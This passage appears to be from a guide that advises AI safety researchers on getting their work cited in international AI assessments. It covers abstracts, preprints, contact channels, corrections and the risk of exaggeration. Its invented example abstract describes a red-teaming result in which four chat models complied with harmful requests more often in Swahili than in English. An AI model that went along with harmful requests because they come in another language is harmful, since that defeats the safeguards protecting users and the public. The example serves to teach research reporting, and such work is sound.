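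Replication may be undervalued. When the Panel attributes a claim to "one study", a second study by an unconnected team could change how the Panel words the claim, whether or not it confirms the first result. Replicating a study is probably safer than working on a gap that many groups are rushing to fill. The trial of AI assistance for novices in biology was already finished when the 2026 Report described the evidence as uncertain, so a team that started a similar trial after reading the Report would have finished second.

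### Writing the abstract

A report writer who has to read dozens of papers for one section may take the wording of a finding straight from the abstract. The abstract therefore needs to contain the result, the systems tested, the size of the sample, the uncertainty and the main limits. Consider an invented sentence of a familiar kind:

> We show that leading AI models are highly vulnerable to attacks in low-resource languages, raising serious concerns about global deployment.

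A writer can't cite this accurately without reading the whole paper. The following version, also invented, describes the same experiment:

> In June 2026, we sent 200 harmful requests to four chat models in English and in Swahili. The models complied in 64 of 800 English attempts (8%) and 184 of 800 Swahili attempts (23%), a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 20). The difference ranged from 3 to 31 points across models. We ran the models without the extra filters used in commercial products and did not check whether the answers would help anyone cause harm.

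| Vague wording | Problem for the report writer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "leading AI models" | Could mean any number of models from any year | Four chat models, tested in June 2026 |
| "highly vulnerable" | No rate and nothing to compare it with | 23% against 8% |
| "low-resource languages" | The study tested one of many | Swahili |
| "serious concerns about global deployment" | A judgement about products the study didn't test | Two stated limits |

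The same 200 requests went to all four models, and a request that one model answers is more likely to get an answer from another, so the 800 attempts in each language are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a confidence interval of about 11.5 to 18.5 points. Resampling whole requests instead of single attempts accounts for the dependence between attempts and would usually give a wider interval, such as the 10 to 20 points in the example.

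The average also hides differences between models. If the differences for the four models were 3, 9, 17 and 31 points, the mean would be 15, even though one developer would have almost no problem and another would have a serious one. Giving both percentages also matters, because a writer who sees only "nearly three times as likely" can't tell whether the rate rose from 8% to 23% or from 0.1% to 0.3%.

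A report writer could use the second version to say that in one test of four models, harmful requests succeeded 23% of the time in Swahili and 8% in English. An editor might cut this to "more often in Swahili than in English", which is less informative but still true. Authors can test their own abstract by shortening it to 20 words and checking whether it is still true. The second version takes up about a quarter of the 1,920 characters that arXiv allows for an abstract, which leaves room to name the models and explain why the question matters.

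Titles should also state the specific finding, because many readers of a reference list will see only the title. "Four chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in Swahili than in English" is duller than a title claiming that AI safety has collapsed, but it is harder to misquote.

### Publishing the paper

There is some evidence that posting a preprint and sharing data help a paper get noticed. Darwin Fu and Jacob Hughey (2019) compared over 74,000 articles in 39 life-science journals and found that those with a preprint received 36% more citations and had a 49% higher score for online attention. Giovanni Colavizza and colleagues (2020) examined over 530,000 articles from the publishers PLOS and BMC and found that those linking to data in a public repository had up to 25% more citations. Neither study was an experiment, so the differences may arise because researchers are more willing to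 post their best work and share its data. Both studies counted academic citations, and the effect on citations in policy reports could be smaller or larger.

A preprint server with permanent versions is better than a personal website, where a file can change or disappear. On arXiv, every version stays available, and a comments field lets authors say what changed. First-time authors may need an endorsement from an established author, which can be hard to get without colleagues in the field. General repositories such as Zenodo don't require an endorsement and also issue permanent identifiers for code and data, though fewer AI researchers browse them.

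When a journal or conference accepts the paper, the authors should add the publication details to the arXiv record. Otherwise, readers of a report that cites the preprint can't easily tell that the paper passed review. The update takes a few minutes and doesn't require a new version.

An experiment on an AI model can become impossible to rerun if the developer withdraws the model, a problem most sciences don't have. Researchers can at least record the exact version, date and settings, and archive the model's outputs. If the outputs contain working attack prompts or dangerous biological information, researchers can publish the score for each test item and withhold the text, or offer a safety institute access. This leaves report writers with less to check, but publishing everything would be irresponsible in such cases.

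The best time to post a paper depends as much on the drafting schedule as on the cut-off date. Planning for the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, so a paper posted by then could influence the first draft, while one posted in November could at most lead to changes in a late draft. Papers aimed at a report due in February should probably appear by the previous summer. The UN Panel has published no cut-off for its May 2027 report, but it wrote its first report in about three months, so a paper posted by the end of 2026 probably has a reasonable chance of being included.

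The IPCC makes this easier for climate scientists by announcing its literature deadlines well in advance, so they can choose a journal and plan their submissions. Either AI body could do the same with almost no effort.

### What gets cited in policy documents

Most research never appears in a policy document. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Werner Marx (2016) checked 191,276 publications on climate change, a subject of obvious interest to governments, and found that policy documents mentioned only 2,341 (1.2%). The true share is probably higher because their database covered a limited set of sources.

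Later studies often use Overton, a larger database that collects documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks and matches their references to research papers. Pablo Dorta-González and colleagues (2024) combined it with data on online attention for nearly 125,000 articles in public policy journals. Articles mentioned in news stories, blogs and social media were more likely to be cited in policy documents, and these mentions were a better predictor than academic citations. Results for open access were mixed, with articles in fully open-access journals less likely to be cited in policy documents than other free articles. Another Overton study, by Henrique Pinheiro and colleagues (2021), found that policy documents were more likely to cite research that crossed disciplines.

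Hiring a publicist may not help researchers get cited in policy documents. Journalists and officials could both be responding to an important result, in which case the news coverage doesn't cause the citations. In a systematic review of 145 studies, Kathryn Oliver and colleagues (2014) found that policymakers most often complained that they couldn't get good, relevant research or that it arrived too late, and that working with researchers was the most common thing that helped.

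The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether governments would use preprints. Within ten months of the first confirmed case, scientists released over 125,000 articles on the disease, and more than 30,000 of these were preprints (Fraser et al., 2021). Yian Yin and colleagues (2021) used Overton to study 37,725 policy documents about COVID-19 from the first months of 2020. These documents drew heavily on new research, but mostly on peer-reviewed papers that scientists also cited often. International bodies such as the World Health Organization made most of the citations, and national governments got much of their science through those bodies. If AI policy works similarly, one citation in an international assessment could bring a paper to many governments that would not otherwise have found it.

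Most preprints kept their conclusions through peer review in a study by Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022), which compared biomedical preprints from early 2020 with the versions that journals published. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, and most of the changes didn't alter the paper's overall message. The study left out preprints that no journal had published by then, which may well have been worse.

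Two episodes show that a paper's formal status can reveal little about its reliability. On 16 June 2020, researchers in Oxford announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest COVID-19 patients. The UK approved its use the same day, almost a week before the preprint and a month before the journal article, and the result held up. A month earlier, *The Lancet* had published a peer-reviewed study that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and the WHO paused part of a large trial in response. The journal retracted the study within two weeks of publication because outside auditors could not access the data.

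AI safety researchers can't expect the same treatment, though. Doctors had a well-understood method, the randomised trial, for deciding which drug results to trust, and journals reviewed pandemic papers unusually fast. Most policy documents in these databases also come from officials, while researchers write the AI assessments and already cite preprints freely. The findings on availability and timing probably apply best to AI safety, because a writer in any field can only use a paper that already exists and is easy to find.

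### Making contact

No AI assessment seems to have a standing process through which any researcher can submit a paper. Several narrower channels exist.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report secretariat | Anyone | An email address for enquiries |
| Specialist review of early drafts | People the writers approach | A chance to suggest missing papers |
| Civil society and industry review | Staff of the organisations consulted | Comments on the consolidated draft |
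| Expert Advisory Panel | Anyone can write to their country's nominee | A reader who comments on the draft |
| AI safety institutes | Mainly collaborators and grant applicants | Joint research and contacts |
| UN Panel | Outside experts, by informal consultation | An invitation to engage, without a form or deadline |
| Global Dialogue call for inputs | Governments and other interested parties | Influence on the Dialogue, and perhaps indirectly on the Panel |
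| Singapore Consensus | Participants in the meetings | A direct say in the research priorities |

The 2026 Report lists the secretariat's address for "any enquiries regarding this publication". This doesn't commit the secretariat to reading papers, so a message should be easy to deal with. Researchers could identify the relevant section, state the finding in one sentence, explain what it would change in the current text, and include the main limitation and a link. According to the UK government, the secretariat also organised the review by civil society and industry for the first full edition, so it is the sensible place for an organisation to ask about taking part.

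The Report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, according to DSIT's summary of the principles behind it. A paper that challenges a finding could therefore be useful to the Report's writers even if it doesn't convince them.

Researchers can also find people to contact through the Report's lists. The names of the informal reviewers are public, and a specialist among them may know which papers a section still lacks. It is normal for academics to write to someone who has published on the same narrow subject, but sending the same paper to all 33 writers would probably do more harm than good.

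The national route differs between countries. According to the Australian Government, Bronwyn Fox was the country's panel member for the first full edition, and its contributors were a temporary expert group and three organisations: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New and Harmony Intelligence. All three organisations also reviewed the 2026 Report, so an Australian academic without an invitation might do better to approach one of them first than the secretariat in London. Researchers elsewhere can look for similar organisations, since the 2026 reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia, India's Digital Futures Lab and the companies Digital Umuganda and Qhala.

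Safety institutes have ties to the assessments but don't control them. The UK institute has a part in the secretariat, and staff from the institutes of Japan, South Korea and the UK contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. A joint study with an institute would put an outside researcher in contact with people who know the assessments' writers. This works best for researchers who already have a method or dataset that an institute needs.

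The UN Panel sounds the most open, but it has explained the least about how to take part. António Guterres invited outside experts to engage with its members when the first brief came out. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), which quotes his post, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) mention no address, form or deadline. In its report, the Panel promises "structured consultations". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ, more information will appear on the Panel's website. For now, anyone can join a United Nations mailing list for occasional updates.

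Two other UN calls could be mistaken for a call for evidence. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* was for Panel members and has closed. The call covered by IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gathered input for the governments' meeting in Geneva. The Panel has said it will take account of the Dialogue's outcomes, so a submission to a future Dialogue could reach it indirectly.

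The organisers of the 2025 Singapore meeting sent participants a consultation draft and revised it in response to their comments. Researchers therefore needed an invitation to the meeting to contribute, and there doesn't appear to have been a public consultation on the 2026 text. The contributors include people from large companies and from small organisations such as Palisade Research, Trajectory Labs and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. AI Safety Asia, the Digital Futures Lab and the Future Society each contributed to the Consensus and reviewed the Safety Report, so working with any of them could help researchers get their work into both assessments.

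Researchers without an institution start at a disadvantage, but they can still contribute. Two of the Safety Report's writers, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, list themselves as independent, though Sastry previously worked at OpenAI. For someone less well connected, the most practical steps are probably to find a co-author who has published in the area, submit to a conference that reviews papers anonymously, and ask one suitable organisation to read the work.

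Researchers outside the main centres may have better access through the UN Panel. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, and South Africa and Pakistan both have members on the Panel but no nominees on the Safety Report's 2026 list. Members have no duty to represent research from their own countries, but they are probably more likely than the Safety Report's writers to recognise what a local study adds.

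Local researchers can also provide evidence that the big laboratories lack. The Panel devotes a box to languages that AI serves badly. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. Finding such errors requires speakers of the language and some medical knowledge, but not a large computing budget. Publishing at least the abstract and main results in English would make this work much easier for the assessments' writers to use.

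For comparison, climate scientists who want to help write IPCC reports can ask their government's focal point, or an organisation with observer status, to nominate them as authors. Reviewers use a form to link each comment to a page and line. Groups of early-career scientists have reviewed drafts together, which gives newcomers some practice and the authors extra readers. AI researchers can use the same comment format, since a comment that identifies the exact sentence and supplies a reference is easier to act on than a general complaint.

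### After publication

The quickest way to find a citation in the Safety Report is to search the PDF for a distinctive phrase from the paper's title. Searching for a surname can fail because the reference list shortens long author lists. Researchers can then search for the reference number, since the report may cite one paper in several sections. Overton and Google Scholar can find other policy documents that cite the paper, but both miss some, and neither shows whether a document described the result correctly.

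If an assessment doesn't represent a paper well, the paper's author should work out whether the problem is an error or a difference of opinion. The IPCC adopted a procedure for errors in 2011, after its mistake about the Himalayan glaciers. Anyone can report a possible error, but the procedure covers only mistakes that the report's writers could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes newer findings and differences of opinion. Neither AI body appears to have published a similar procedure, but researchers can still use the distinction when they write to the secretariat. It would be hard for the secretariat to dismiss a message saying that a sentence confuses human working time with an agent's operating time, but it is unlikely to act on one saying that the Report should have given the paper more space.

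A message requesting a correction should quote both the Report's sentence and the passage it misstates, and propose wording of about the same length. Even if the published text isn't changed, the next edition's writers may start from the corrected version. Authors can also add a note to the paper's web page explaining what the cited number does and doesn't mean, which would help journalists and officials too.

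Sometimes the author's own result changes. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) studied papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. After a failed replication, only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. Just posting a corrected version is evidently not enough. It is better to show the old and new figures side by side, explain why they differ and write directly to the bodies that cited the old figure. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, a month after the Safety Report came out, so a future edition could use the corrected figures.

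### The temptation to exaggerate

If a citation in an international report helps researchers win grants or jobs, they have an incentive to claim more than their data show, and advice on getting cited may encourage this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, perhaps because reviewers are more lenient with interesting results. In AI safety, funders who worry about catastrophe may also favor alarming results, while companies may favor reassuring ones.

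Exaggeration in a source spreads easily. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities and found that 40% contained exaggerated advice. When a press release contained exaggerated advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. But there was little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage.

A later experiment by Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) supports this. They worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases and randomly assigned some to have claims that matched the strength of the evidence. News outlets covered 55% of the press releases in each group. Journalists reading press releases differ from scientists reading abstracts for a report, but it's hard to see why the scientists would be more put off by cautious claims.

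Too much caution also makes a paper harder to cite. If every sentence of an abstract says that something "may potentially" happen, a report writer has no finding to cite and will use a bolder paper instead. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting exact numbers, because they can state firmly that four models complied 23% of the time without implying anything about a fifth model.

Researchers can keep measurements in a paper's results and put any forecast in the discussion, with its assumptions. This follows Yoshua Bengio's distinction between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate. He drew it at an event where a reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times, Bengio said shouting loudly is a problem because "someone else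 can also shout very loudly".

Other safeguards have to be in place before the results come in. Researchers can register their hypotheses and analysis plan, state which outcome would count against those hypotheses, ask someone who doubts the conclusion to read the draft, and commit to publishing even if they find no effect. The trial of AI assistance for novices found no significant difference on its main outcome, yet it is one of the most informative studies on the subject because it tested people and not just models.

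The assessment bodies could ask authors to check the sentence that describes their result, and ask an independent specialist whether the result deserves the space. Authors would catch technical mistakes but might object to a fair criticism, so they shouldn't have a veto. Employers and funders also have a role, in how they measure impact. Haunschild and Bornmann (2017) recommended against using mentions in policy documents for this purpose until databases covered more sources. Coverage has improved since then, but a count still gives the same weight to a finding that changed an official's mind and one cited in a long list of references.
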